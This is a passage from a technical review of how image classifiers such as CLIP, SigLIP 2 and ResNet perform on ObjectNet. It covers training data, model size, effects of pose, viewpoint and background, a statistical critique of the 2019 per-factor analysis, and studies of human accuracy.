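β(*x*, *z*) = expit(*w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*z*) + *b*)

This replaces the fitted line with a plane. The web datasets have no class labels, so the researchers created test labels by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. The table gives average effective robustness on ObjectNet in percentage points.

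| CLIP-style models | Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models trained for the study | YFCC | 3.32 | 1.27 |
| 14 models trained for the study | LAION | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models | YFCC | 5.68 | −0.22 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models | LAION | 6.94 | −1.35 |

With both references, most of the apparent advantage disappears. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

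This result means that a model's ObjectNet score is roughly what one would expect from its accuracy on ImageNet and on pictures like its own training data, though the score itself doesn't change. This fits the view that the training pictures are decisive, but it doesn't show what models learn from them.

The study also can't show where the best models' improvement comes from. The method requires access to the training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC. The models trained for the study learned from at most about 15 million web pairs and gained only a few points, whereas the best CLIP model scores 37 points above ResNet-101. The plane also fits ObjectNet less closely than it fits ImageNetV2.

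### Model size and the amount of data

Size has a large effect among OpenAI's own CLIP models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list ViT-B/32, one of the smaller ones, at 63.4% on ImageNet and 44.1% on ObjectNet. It drops 19.2 points, so it recovers about 55% of the 2019 drop, taking that drop as 42.5 points. The best CLIP model, with ImageNet's class names, drops 6.2 points and recovers 85%. Both models learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs with the same training task.

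The larger model also uses smaller image patches and higher-resolution images, so the number of parameters may not explain the whole difference. The two evaluations may also have used different class names, which could explain a few points but not 26. SigLIP 2 models show the same pattern.

This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues, who cite CLIP's results as evidence that model size doesn't affect robustness. They mean that CLIP models of all sizes follow one trend, which lies above the trend for ImageNet classifiers. Larger models are higher on that trend, where the ObjectNet drop is smaller. The training data may determine which trend a model follows, but a small model still recovers much less of the drop than a large one.

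Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues varied size and data more systematically in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022). They trained CLIP models of five sizes on public LAION datasets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs. Training lasted for 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats, though the researchers could not afford every combination for the largest models. They then fitted a power law to the best results at each level of computation:

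*E* = *a* · *C*^*k*

*E* is the error rate, *C* is the computation used in training, and *a* and *k* are fitted numbers. A more negative *k* means errors fall faster. The shifted test sets in the table are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

| Training data | *k*, ImageNet | *k*, average of five shifted test sets | Fall in shifted-set errors with ten times the computation |
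|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 26% |
| OpenAI's private dataset | −0.16 | −0.24 | 42% |

The architectures were the same and the training procedures similar, so Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The OpenAI figures come from only three models, and ObjectNet is only one part of the average. Still, the result is consistent with ObjectNet scores for individual models. At the ViT-B/32 size, the LAION model scores 43.9% and the OpenAI model 44.1%. LAION's much larger G/14 model is clearly ahead of the best CLIP model on ImageNet but only slightly ahead on ObjectNet.

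A larger dataset does not always help. With short training, two small models did no better, or did worse, when trained on 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million. The larger dataset helped them only when training was extended to 34 billion samples. At the larger ViT-L/14 size, a model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs scored 75.2% on ImageNet, below the 75.5% of OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million pairs.

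The LAION data are not fully independent of CLIP, because LAION used an OpenAI CLIP model to select image-text pairs whose text matched the picture. This filtering may have carried some of CLIP's biases into the data.

The largest recent comparison leaves out ObjectNet. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 models on nine qualities, including robustness to unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It found that larger training sets improved most of the qualities and that vision-language models were fairly robust. But it measured this robustness on ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and three sets of stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. These test changes of style, whereas ObjectNet contains ordinary photographs of objects in unusual positions. No broad comparison from 2026 seems to include ObjectNet either.

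### Removing web pictures that resemble ObjectNet

Web-trained models might do well on ObjectNet because their training data include very similar photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing those photographs and training again. They started with LAION-400M and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, which reflects both content and style.

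For each ObjectNet photograph, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the photograph than that one. Every model was a ViT-B/32.

| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION with ImageNet added | none | 68.7 | 44.0 |
| LAION with ImageNet added | 266,025 | 68.8 | 43.7 |
| LAION alone | none | 62.1 | 44.8 |
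| LAION alone | 266,025 | 62.3 | 42.8 |

With ImageNet added, ObjectNet accuracy hardly changed. With LAION alone, it fell by 2.0 points, but much of that difference may be chance variation between training runs, because removing pictures that resembled other test sets lowered accuracy about as much. ObjectNet accuracy was also 42.8% after the researchers removed pictures close to ImageNet Sketch, and after they removed those close to ImageNet's validation set.

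Very close matches between training and test pictures explain little of CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet. They explain somewhat more on ImageNet Sketch, where the same procedure removed 8.3 million training pictures and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%.

However, the experiment removed only about 0.1% of the training pictures and left many that were almost as similar to ObjectNet photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the remaining pictures whose similarity to an ObjectNet photograph was at least 90% of the cutoff. They found about 1.56 million in LAION, 30 times as many as the 52,000 in ImageNet. When they instead removed 50 million or more of the pictures closest to ImageNet's validation set, ObjectNet accuracy fell faster than when they removed pictures at random.

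The relevance of the training pictures also seems to matter more than their total number. A model trained on the 100 million pictures closest to six test sets, including ObjectNet, scored 43.6% on ObjectNet. One trained on 100 million pictures chosen only to avoid repetition scored 39.6%. The first selection used the test pictures, so it is useful for studying the cause of the improvement but would not be a fair way to build a model.

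### Checks for leaked test photographs

Direct leaks of test photographs into the training data are an even less likely explanation. Radford and colleagues report that ObjectNet's photographs are newer than CLIP's training set, so the two can't overlap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M for near-duplicates of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in the classes it shares with ImageNet and found none. The same search found 1,553 for ImageNet Sketch.

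Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M for test images using a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recolours a picture. They found matches for 0.10% of ObjectNet's photographs, compared with 1.02% of ImageNet's and 5.15% of ImageNet Sketch's images. Some of the ImageNet Sketch matches were false, often because of plain backgrounds, and the same may be true for ObjectNet. Even if every ObjectNet match were real and the model recognised those photographs only because they were in its training data, its ObjectNet accuracy would be too high by 0.1 percentage points.

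None of these checks covers the training data of SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder. A leak large enough to explain their scores would have to include thousands of ObjectNet photographs.

### Learning about unusual poses or seeing more of them

Two explanations remain for why web pictures help so much. Models may have learned something general about objects that lets them recognise a chair in a position where they have never seen one. Or the web may contain enough photographs of chairs lying on their sides.

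CLIP's poor result on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, favours the second explanation. CLIP reads only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures like these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve poor generalisation and instead relies on a training set so varied that most test pictures will resemble something in it.

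The removal experiment somewhat supports the first explanation, because CLIP kept its ObjectNet accuracy when trained without the closest matches. LAION is also less similar to ObjectNet than its size suggests. It has almost 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet but contains the closest match for only 63% of ObjectNet's photographs. ImageNet contains the closest match for the rest, partly because so many of its pictures show the right classes.

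But the similarity measure doesn't separate an object's pose from its identity, colour or surroundings. For a test photo of an overturned chair in a bedroom, an upright chair in a similar bedroom might count as closer than an overturned chair in a garden. The experiment could therefore have left thousands of overturned chairs in the training data.

Both explanations can also be true. A model might learn how overturning changes an object's appearance from pictures of stools and tables, then apply that to chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues similarly ask whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing only sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. To test this on ObjectNet, researchers would have to label web pictures by pose, remove every overturned chair while keeping other overturned furniture, and retrain the model. LAION-400M is public, but none of these studies sorted its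 pictures by pose.

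## Tests of rotation, viewpoint and background one at a time

CLIP's lead of 37 to 40 points over ResNet-101 on ObjectNet is averaged over all rotations, viewpoints and rooms, so it could come from recognising overturned objects better, from relying less on familiar rooms, or from something unrelated to the three controlled factors. Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by factor in 2019, but their method would have shown a gap even for a factor with no effect. The evidence for later models comes from other image sets, mostly rendered or generated by computer. It suggests large pretrained models lose little accuracy when a picture is tilted or the camera moves around an object, but still lose a lot when objects are in extreme poses.

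### The 2019 breakdown for ResNet-152

ObjectNet records the room, rotation and viewpoint that the worker was told to use for each photograph. Barbu and colleagues used these records to compare ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy across conditions in the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The gap between the best and worst conditions was 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and viewpoint. They wrote that accuracy is "mostly restored" to ImageNet levels with only the better conditions, but gave no figure.

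To calculate these gaps, the researchers ranked the conditions from best to worst within each class, then averaged the best results across all classes, the second-best results, and so on. The gaps are therefore not simple differences between, for example, all kitchen photographs and all bedroom photographs. Ranking within each class is useful because a network that relies on the background might recognize plates best in kitchens and hair dryers best in washrooms, and a plain average by room would hide both effects.

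Unfortunately, the ranking also turns chance into a gap. Suppose that a network recognises 29% of the photographs of some object, whatever the room. With 41 photographs per room, it should get about 12 right in each, but the counts will vary, just as ten coin tosses don't always give five heads. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Room | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
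|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| Washroom | 41 | 12 | 29% |
| Bedroom | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| Kitchen | 41 | 9 | 22% |

The best room scores 15 points higher than the worst by chance, since the room makes no difference. In the next class, the kitchen might score highest. Averaging each room's scores across classes would cancel out these chance differences. But ranking the rooms within each class before averaging groups the highest scores together and the lowest scores together, so the gap remains however many classes there are.

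### The gap to expect from chance

The 2019 paper does not estimate how large a gap chance would produce. The following is a rough calculation from its published figures. For *n* photographs and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

The overlap classes have 18,574 photographs, or about 164 per class and 41 per class in each room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error for one class in one room is about 7 points. Even if true accuracy is the same in every condition, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ on average by 2.06 standard errors with four conditions and 1.69 with three.

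| Factor | Conditions | Photographs per class and condition | Standard error | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 41 | 7.1 | 15 | 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 6.1 | 10 | 15 |

On these figures, chance alone could explain the whole background gap and two-thirds of the viewpoint gap.

Differences in accuracy between classes make the gaps expected by chance somewhat smaller, because accuracy varies less by chance when it is close to 0 or 100%. ResNet-152 got less than 5% on some classes and over 60% on others. If a third of the classes had a true accuracy of 5%, a third 25% and a third 57%, the average would still be 29%, but the expected gaps would be about 12 points for background and 9 for viewpoint. Uneven numbers of photographs make the expected gaps larger. The researchers discarded almost half of the submissions, so some rooms and viewpoints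 must have fewer photographs than the calculation assumes.

Real and chance differences also don't simply add up. If they are independent, their squares add, so a rough estimate of the real gap is

√(reported gap² − chance gap²)

This gives 11 to 12 points for viewpoint, depending on which chance gap is used, and 3 to 9 points for background. Viewpoint therefore probably mattered to ResNet-152, but the evidence that background did is weak.

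The rotation gap is harder to judge because the paper does not report how many groups it sorted the 50 rotations into. If each rotation were its own group, each class would have only about three photographs per group. Many classes would then have one rotation with every photograph classified correctly and another with every photograph classified wrongly, so the gap would be close to 100 points. The reported 20-point gap must come from broader groups or leave out the extremes. With five or six equal groups, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 to 22 points.

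The reported gaps need to be compared with what chance alone would produce, though rotation and background may still have had an effect. One way to do this is to shuffle the room labels among the photographs of each class, repeat the ranking many times, and see how much larger the real gap is than the shuffled ones.

### Keeping only the best conditions

The claim that good conditions mostly restore ImageNet-level accuracy has the same flaw if the researchers chose the conditions and measured the accuracy on the same photographs, and they don't mention using separate ones. Four rooms and three viewpoints make 12 combinations, with about 14 photographs per class in each. The standard error is then about 12 points, so even if rooms and viewpoints had no effect, the best of the 12 combinations would be about 20 points above average by luck. Picking the best combination for each class would then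 raise ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to about 49%. Selecting by rotation as well would make the groups smaller and the apparent improvement larger.

Even at face value, the three gaps look too small to support the claim. If accuracy in the best condition for each factor is above average by half the gap, choosing the best room, rotation and viewpoint adds 7.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 25 points. That would raise ResNet-152 to 54%, well below the 69 to 74% implied by a drop of 40 to 45 points. The factors could interact so that the best combination adds more than 25 points, but the paper has no figures showing this.

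One NeurIPS reviewer praised the claim as crucial because it seemed to rule out other main causes, such as lighting. A fairer test would choose the best conditions on half the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half. That would remove the effect of luck, but it still would not rule out causes such as lighting, because a washroom may be brighter than a bedroom and a view from above may show less clutter than a view from the side.

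### Limits set by the later ObjectNet scores

There seems to be no published breakdown by rotation, viewpoint or background for CLIP or any later model on ObjectNet. The papers give only total scores. Producing a breakdown would not be hard, since the dataset comes with annotations for each photograph.

A high overall accuracy limits how badly a model can do in any one condition. Perception Encoder gets 11.8% of the overlap photographs wrong. If all those mistakes were in the same third of the photographs, such as those from one viewpoint, its accuracy there would still be 100 − 3 × 11.8, or about 65%. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on any half of the rotations must be at least 76%. ResNet-152's accuracy on its own harder half can't be above its average of 29%. Perception Encoder must therefore be at least 47 points better on that half, although differences in how the two teams ran the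 test could change this by several points.

CLIP's overall score is consistent with a much more serious weakness on some viewpoints or rotations. It gets 27.7% of its answers wrong, so its accuracy could in principle be as low as 17% for one viewpoint or 45% for half of the rotations.

### Rendered objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated rotation by using 17 detailed 3D computer models instead of real objects. Each model belonged to an ImageNet class. They turned each one around each of three axes in steps of two degrees and rendered every position against each of three backgrounds, two photographs of suitable surroundings and one plain grey. This gave 180 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 pictures per object, or 27,540 in all. Pictures within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline, and the rest counted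 as unusual poses.

Poor rendering could also cause mistakes, so the researchers kept only the objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, which left 17 of about 30 candidates. Most of the 38 networks in the study scored above 80% on the upright pictures, which suggests that the rendering was not a major problem.

All 38 networks were less accurate on unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points and averaging 29.5. The largest Noisy Student network, trained on 300 million Google images, had the smallest drop. SWAG did no better, despite training on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included randomly rotated and slanted images, while SWAG's included only cropped and mirrored ones. Network size also mattered, since a Noisy Student network with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million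 did no better than many networks trained on much smaller datasets.

CLIP was the exception among the networks with large training sets. Its accuracy fell substantially on unusual poses, and it ranked below Noisy Student and SWAG. But the study used three of the smaller CLIP models, not the one that scores 72.3% on ObjectNet. Noisy Student and SWAG also had an advantage because they were trained further on ImageNet's classes, while CLIP was not. Prompts with words such as "upside-down" improved CLIP's accuracy slightly, but they did worse than the standard set of 80 prompts when the objects were upright.

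Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned by 90 degrees, rather than fully upside down. Most networks found rotations within the plane of the picture, which keep the same side of the object in view, slightly easier than rotations that bring another side into view. Noisy Student's accuracy hardly fell when the whole picture was turned, as expected from its training, but it was not fully robust when the object alone was turned.

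The same pictures can also be used to test the effects of pose and background separately. Replacing the photographic background with grey made most networks less accurate on unusual poses but made the best ones more accurate. Rotating the background behind an upright object made the weaker networks less accurate and barely affected the best ones. The weaker networks seem to use the background as a clue, while the best ones apparently recognise an unusually posed object better when an upright background is removed, such as the road behind an overturned truck.

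Several changes at once are much harder. Turning an object around all three axes cost the networks another 6 to 16.5 points compared with one axis, and making it smaller as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

accuracy when turned and shrunk ≈ accuracy when turned × accuracy when shrunk

A network that is right 80% of the time for rotated objects and 80% of the time for small ones would thus be right about 64% of the time for objects that are both. ObjectNet varies three factors in every photograph, so if they combine in the same way, three moderate weaknesses could together cause a large accuracy drop.

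Rendered objects are an imperfect substitute for ObjectNet's photographs, partly because only about six of the 17, including the three chairs, the bicycle and the lamp, have a counterpart among ObjectNet's household objects. The others include an airliner, a fire engine, a tank and a hammerhead shark. People rarely photograph a fire engine standing on its nose, but household objects such as mugs and hammers often lie on their sides. If pretrained models learn from the poses in their training images, this test will make them look worse than ObjectNet does.

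Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on real objects, using about 10,000 frames from videos in which people walked around everyday objects such as a bench or a toaster. The frames covered ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same classes. Four networks with very large training sets, two of them CLIP models, showed almost no difference. Like ObjectNet's images, these frames are real photographs of household things, but the objects stay upright. The result therefore gives good evidence about the effect of moving the camera around an object, but little about the effect of turning the object over.

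### People and models on the same poses

A model may fail on a picture because the pose hides everything distinctive about the object, as when a jeep is seen from below. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) therefore tested people on the same pictures as the networks in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object without any background and, for each picture, gave 24 people and the networks the same two names to choose from.

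With unlimited time, people were right for 98.9% of the rotated objects, so the pictures did contain enough information. Five networks fine-tuned on ImageNet fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. Models trained on both images and text varied widely:

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
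| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| SWAG | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, is the most relevant of these for ObjectNet. It scored 84.0%, but guessing alone would give 50%. If a viewer who doesn't recognise the object picks either name at random, an accuracy of *a* means the viewer recognises 2*a* − 1 of the objects. On that assumption, SigLIP recognises 68%, SWAG 40%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 95% and people 98%.

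The choice of pictures makes the models look worse than they would on random poses. The researchers took 51 rotated pictures that Noisy Student got right and 45 that it got wrong. It fails on only about 14.5% of random poses, according to Ollikka and colleagues, but its failures make up 47% of the rotated pictures. The five ImageNet networks scored 80.0% on the pictures Noisy Student got right and 54.2% on the ones it got wrong. If those failures made up 14.5% of the pictures, the networks would average about 76% instead of 67%. That is still far below people, who did equally well on both groups.

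People lost their advantage when they had little time. They were right 88.4% of the time when rotated objects were shown for 150 milliseconds and 69.8% when they were shown for 40. A flickering pattern followed each picture to stop further processing. Even with so little time, people made different mistakes from the networks. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, whereas most people saw the overall shape correctly even in 40 milliseconds.

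Gemini's result suggests that unusual poses were not a fundamental obstacle for pretrained models even in 2024, although Google has not published enough about its training to explain why the model did so much better than GPT-4o. All the models in the test are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with their successors.

### Rendered scenes with one change at a time

*PUG* (2023) presents a collection of more realistic images that Meta researchers made with a video-game engine. Its ImageNet test has 88,328 pictures of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and each picture has one factor changed. The table gives top-1 accuracy when the object turns as if on a turntable, tips forwards or backwards, or tips sideways, and when only the background changes.

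| Network | ImageNet | Turntable | Tipped forwards or backwards | Tipped sideways | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 33.0 |

Every network has much more trouble recognizing an object that has been tipped over than one that has been turned on a turntable. CLIP beats ResNet-101 by 6.7 points on the turntable, but by only 0.8 when the object tips sideways and 0.2 when the background changes. These leads are far smaller than its lead on ObjectNet, even allowing for this ResNet-101 being better trained than the one Radford and colleagues used.

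However, the renderings seem to cause many of the mistakes. Changing only the lighting brings all 11 networks in the study below 20% accuracy, and CLIP ViT-L/14 down to 4.3%. A network that did this badly in ordinary dim rooms could not score 70% on ObjectNet. Comparisons within a row are therefore more useful than the absolute scores, and they support the finding that tipping matters more than turning.

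A similar study, *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022), supports the same conclusion. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs scored 31.9% on objects in standard positions, 15.9% when the pose varied and 26.8% when the background varied. Varying the pose therefore cut its accuracy by half, and varying the background cut it by about a sixth. But the model recognised less than a third of the objects even under the best conditions, so it is again a poor guide to models that recognise most of ObjectNet.

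Some studies of CLIP repeat the selection problem of 2019. *Objaverse* (2022) compares accuracy on a random view of an object with the chance of being right in at least one of 12 views. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) finds that CLIP's accuracy from the best viewpoint is 40.1 points above its average of 23.8%. Viewpoint surely explains part of these gaps, but selecting the best result across views also inflates them by chance.

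### Viewpoint tests with different CLIP models

CLIP-type models of the same size can differ greatly in their sensitivity to viewpoint. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, tested four of them on ordinary pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and on ImageNet-V+, a set of rendered objects seen from unusual viewpoints. All four scored between 86 and 89% on the ordinary pictures, but on ImageNet-V+ OpenAI's CLIP scored 45.8%, OpenCLIP 53.2%, EVA-CLIP 61.1% and MetaCLIP 66.4%. The four use similar image encoders but different training data and procedures, so contrastive training alone does not determine how sensitive a model is to viewpoint.

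The researchers then fine-tuned OpenCLIP on a mixture of ImageNet and 4.6 million captioned pictures that show the same objects from many sides. The procedure pulls the vectors for different views of an object together, focusing on the views that are furthest from the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet-V+ rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet did not suffer. This supports the idea that models improve on unusual views when trained on more of them. Some of the gain may come from training on rendered objects, since many of the new training pictures were rendered, as were the test images.

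Unusual poses again seem to do less harm in real photographs. Ruan and colleagues had LLaVA-13b, a chat model that uses CLIP as its image encoder, describe photographs from the OOD-CV dataset. By the strictest measure, it named the right kind of object in 45.4% of the ordinary photographs and 48.6% of those with unusual poses, compared with 21.2% of the images in ImageNet-V+. The two groups of photographs may differ in other ways, but unusual poses did not cause a large drop in accuracy.

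### Labelled photographs from ImageNet

Another way to avoid rendering is to sort existing photographs by factor. *ImageNet-X* (2022) adds labels for 16 factors, including pose and background, to ImageNet's validation pictures. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, used ten of these factors to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models not trained on captions. For each factor, they tested whether a model did better on the relevant pictures than its overall accuracy would predict.

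CLIP models did better than the other models on six factors, including colour, texture and unusually small objects, but worse on pose and about the same on background. These results suggest that CLIP's ObjectNet scores don't come from a special ability to handle unusual poses or rooms.

Training data mattered in these tests too. CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data did better on pose and background than those trained on LAION, and models trained on LAION datasets of different sizes all followed one trend. This fits the relatively large ObjectNet drop of LAION's G/14 model.

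These are real photographs that people chose to put online, but their poses differ from ObjectNet's. *ImageNet-X* finds that pose varies more often for dogs than for other classes, and recognizing a curled-up dog is a different problem from recognizing an upside-down teapot. The measure is also relative, so a CLIP model can do worse than predicted on pose and still be more accurate than an older network.

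### Generated backgrounds and viewpoints

The newest test of this kind, COVAR, consists of 396,000 AI-edited photographs. To build it, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a desert, a living room or a railway track. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 pictures by tilting, flipping, shifting, cropping or shrinking it, or by generating a new viewpoint.

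The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, by an average of 23.8 points, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. To find out whether the background caused the mistakes, the researchers hid parts of each picture and measured which parts the model's answer depended on. Wrong answers that depended mainly on the background made up 9.1% of the model's mistakes on ImageNet and 15.6% on the edited pictures. Most mistakes still involved the object itself, which the model often confused with a similar class, such as a chimpanzee with another ape.

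Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows top-1 accuracy for four of them on the pictures with new backgrounds and on versions of those pictures with further changes.

| Model | New background | Tilted up to 45° | Upside down | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Best CLIP model | 57.6 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 27.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (SO, 224 pixels) | 63.3 | 58.6 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
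| DFN ViT-H (378 pixels) | 65.2 | 61.7 | 55.0 | 36.7 |

The larger models are much less sensitive to tilting. A tilt lowers the small CLIP model's accuracy by 17.8 points and the best one's by only 4.5, and turning the picture upside down lowers them by 21.1 and 8.1. Both models had the same training data, so this is clear evidence that a larger model can handle this kind of rotation better. It probably explains part of the gap between their ObjectNet scores, though ObjectNet's rotations usually also show another side of the object.

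The new viewpoints seem to reduce accuracy far more. All 18 models lost between 26 and 34 points, with no sign that larger or newer models lose less. Viewpoint may still be an unsolved problem for all of them, or many of the pictures may be faulty. The program Zero123++ made each picture from a single, already edited photograph, so it had to generate the parts of the object that the photograph didn't show. If it gave a warplane a shapeless underside, no model could be expected to recognise it. The paper describes no check of whether people can still name the objects.

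Results on ObjectNet favour the second explanation. Its photographs also vary in viewpoint, yet the larger SigLIP 2 models score at least as high on it as on ImageNet. That would be very hard if an ordinary change of viewpoint lowered their accuracy by about 30 points. COVAR's classes also differ from ObjectNet's, as they are largely animals, vehicles and large fixtures, such as zebras, submarines and suspension bridges.

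Even for real changes of viewpoint, a model can score well on ObjectNet without representing an object the same way from every side. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests whether image encoders can match the parts of an object across different views. SigLIP 2 gets much worse at this as the views move further apart, while the original CLIP and DINOv3 decline less. Yet SigLIP 2 scores well above CLIP on ObjectNet. A model can name a chair seen from behind if it has enough evidence to rule out the other classes, even if it can't match each leg to the same leg in another view.

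## Human accuracy and images that people cannot recognise

Perception Encoder still gets 11.8% of the overlap photographs wrong, but probably no model could get all of them right, because some have the wrong label and others show too little of the object for anyone to name it. Nobody has checked the whole dataset for such faults. The highest achievable score is probably around 95%, give or take a few points.

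### The 95% figure from 2019

The usual estimate of human accuracy, about 95%, comes from a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues in which seven annotators said which objects were present in a scene. Barbu and colleagues do not report how many photographs they used or how they scored the answers. The annotators consistently mislabelled some photographs, mainly because the object was an unusual example of its class or because the viewpoint hid its shape, as an exactly edge-on view of a plate would.

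Models face a stricter task because they have to choose one name. An annotator who answered "bed, lamp, teapot" was presumably right if the label was "teapot", but a model that answers "lamp" is wrong. Borji similarly objected that naming the things in a scene is different from recognising an isolated object. The human task may have been harder in one respect, since a model chooses from a list of class names, while the annotators may have had to think of the word themselves.

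The pilot's average is also a poor guide to the highest possible score, because it doesn't separate photographs that people cannot recognise from lapses of attention. If each annotator missed a different, random 5% of the photographs, a majority vote of the seven would be wrong on only about one photograph in 5,000, and the highest possible score would be close to 100%. If all seven missed the same 5%, the highest possible score for human viewers would be 95%. The consistent mistakes rule out the first case, but the paper doesn't report how common they were.

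### Correct labels on unrecognisable photographs

ImageNet's labels come from people who voted on what they saw, so a picture that voters could not recognise was unlikely to be included. An ObjectNet label records what the photographer was asked to find, pose and photograph. The photographer knew what the object was, so the label can be correct even if the picture shows only a dark shape. The people who checked the submissions deliberately kept hard pictures like these.

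Barbu and colleagues had reason to trust such pictures because workers got either almost every picture right or almost every picture wrong, which made the unreliable workers easy to spot. Many scattered errors are therefore unlikely, but a careful worker could still misunderstand a word or submit the wrong picture.

While drawing boxes around the objects in the overlap classes, Borji noticed several kinds of difficult photograph:

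- wrong labels, for example on pictures labelled "pillow", "skirt" and "tray"
- objects partly hidden by the hand holding them, such as a sock and a shovel
- objects in dim light or shadow, such as a printer and a hammer
- untypical examples of a class, such as an odd-looking helmet and orange
- objects that look different in motion, such as a fan
- objects that people can identify only by reading the packaging, such as a pet food container

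Borji concluded that a large number of ObjectNet's images are hard even for people, and showed 70 examples, seven of which are printers. But this is one person's judgement, which Borji calls qualitative and "somewhat anecdotal", and the paper gives no error rate. The examples also mix photographs that are impossible to recognise with ones that are only difficult. A perfect recogniser could read the pet food packaging and would probably know the shovel from its visible parts, but it would still be marked wrong on every mislabelled image.

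### How long people need to look

ObjectNet's makers ran the largest human test on the dataset. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues measured how long people need to see an object before they can recognise it. They took 2,500 photographs each from ObjectNet and ImageNet, spread evenly over 50 classes that both datasets share, and cropped each photograph to a square around the object.

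Participants saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. After a scrambled pattern, they chose one of 50 class names, with no time limit. On Mechanical Turk, 2,647 people gave 200,382 answers about the 4,771 photographs that remained after checks. Each photograph had 42 answers, seven at each exposure time. Its minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most participants recognised it.

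Online accuracy was around 90% when people saw each photograph for 10 seconds. To see how much of the remaining error came from distraction or poor screens, the researchers tested 12 people in a laboratory on 200 of the photographs. With 10 seconds of viewing, these people were right nearly 100% of the time, even on the photographs that had needed the longest viewing online. They also had a harder task than the people in the tests with rendered objects, who chose between only two names.

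Mayo and colleagues found that difficulty had a very similar distribution in ObjectNet and ImageNet, with few hard images in either. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier summary of the project, had concluded that ObjectNet is "not significantly harder for humans". If so, the 2019 drop reflects a weakness of the classifiers rather than images too hard for anyone to recognise.

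ObjectNet still has a larger share of photographs that needed 10 seconds. The paper lists the accuracy of dozens of models on these photographs. Every accuracy for ObjectNet is a whole number divided by 345, and every accuracy for ImageNet is a whole number divided by 249, so these must be the numbers of photographs in the two groups. They make up 14.3% of the ObjectNet photographs and 10.6% of the ImageNet ones. The ObjectNet share is about a third larger, but the difference is far too small to explain a drop of 40 points.

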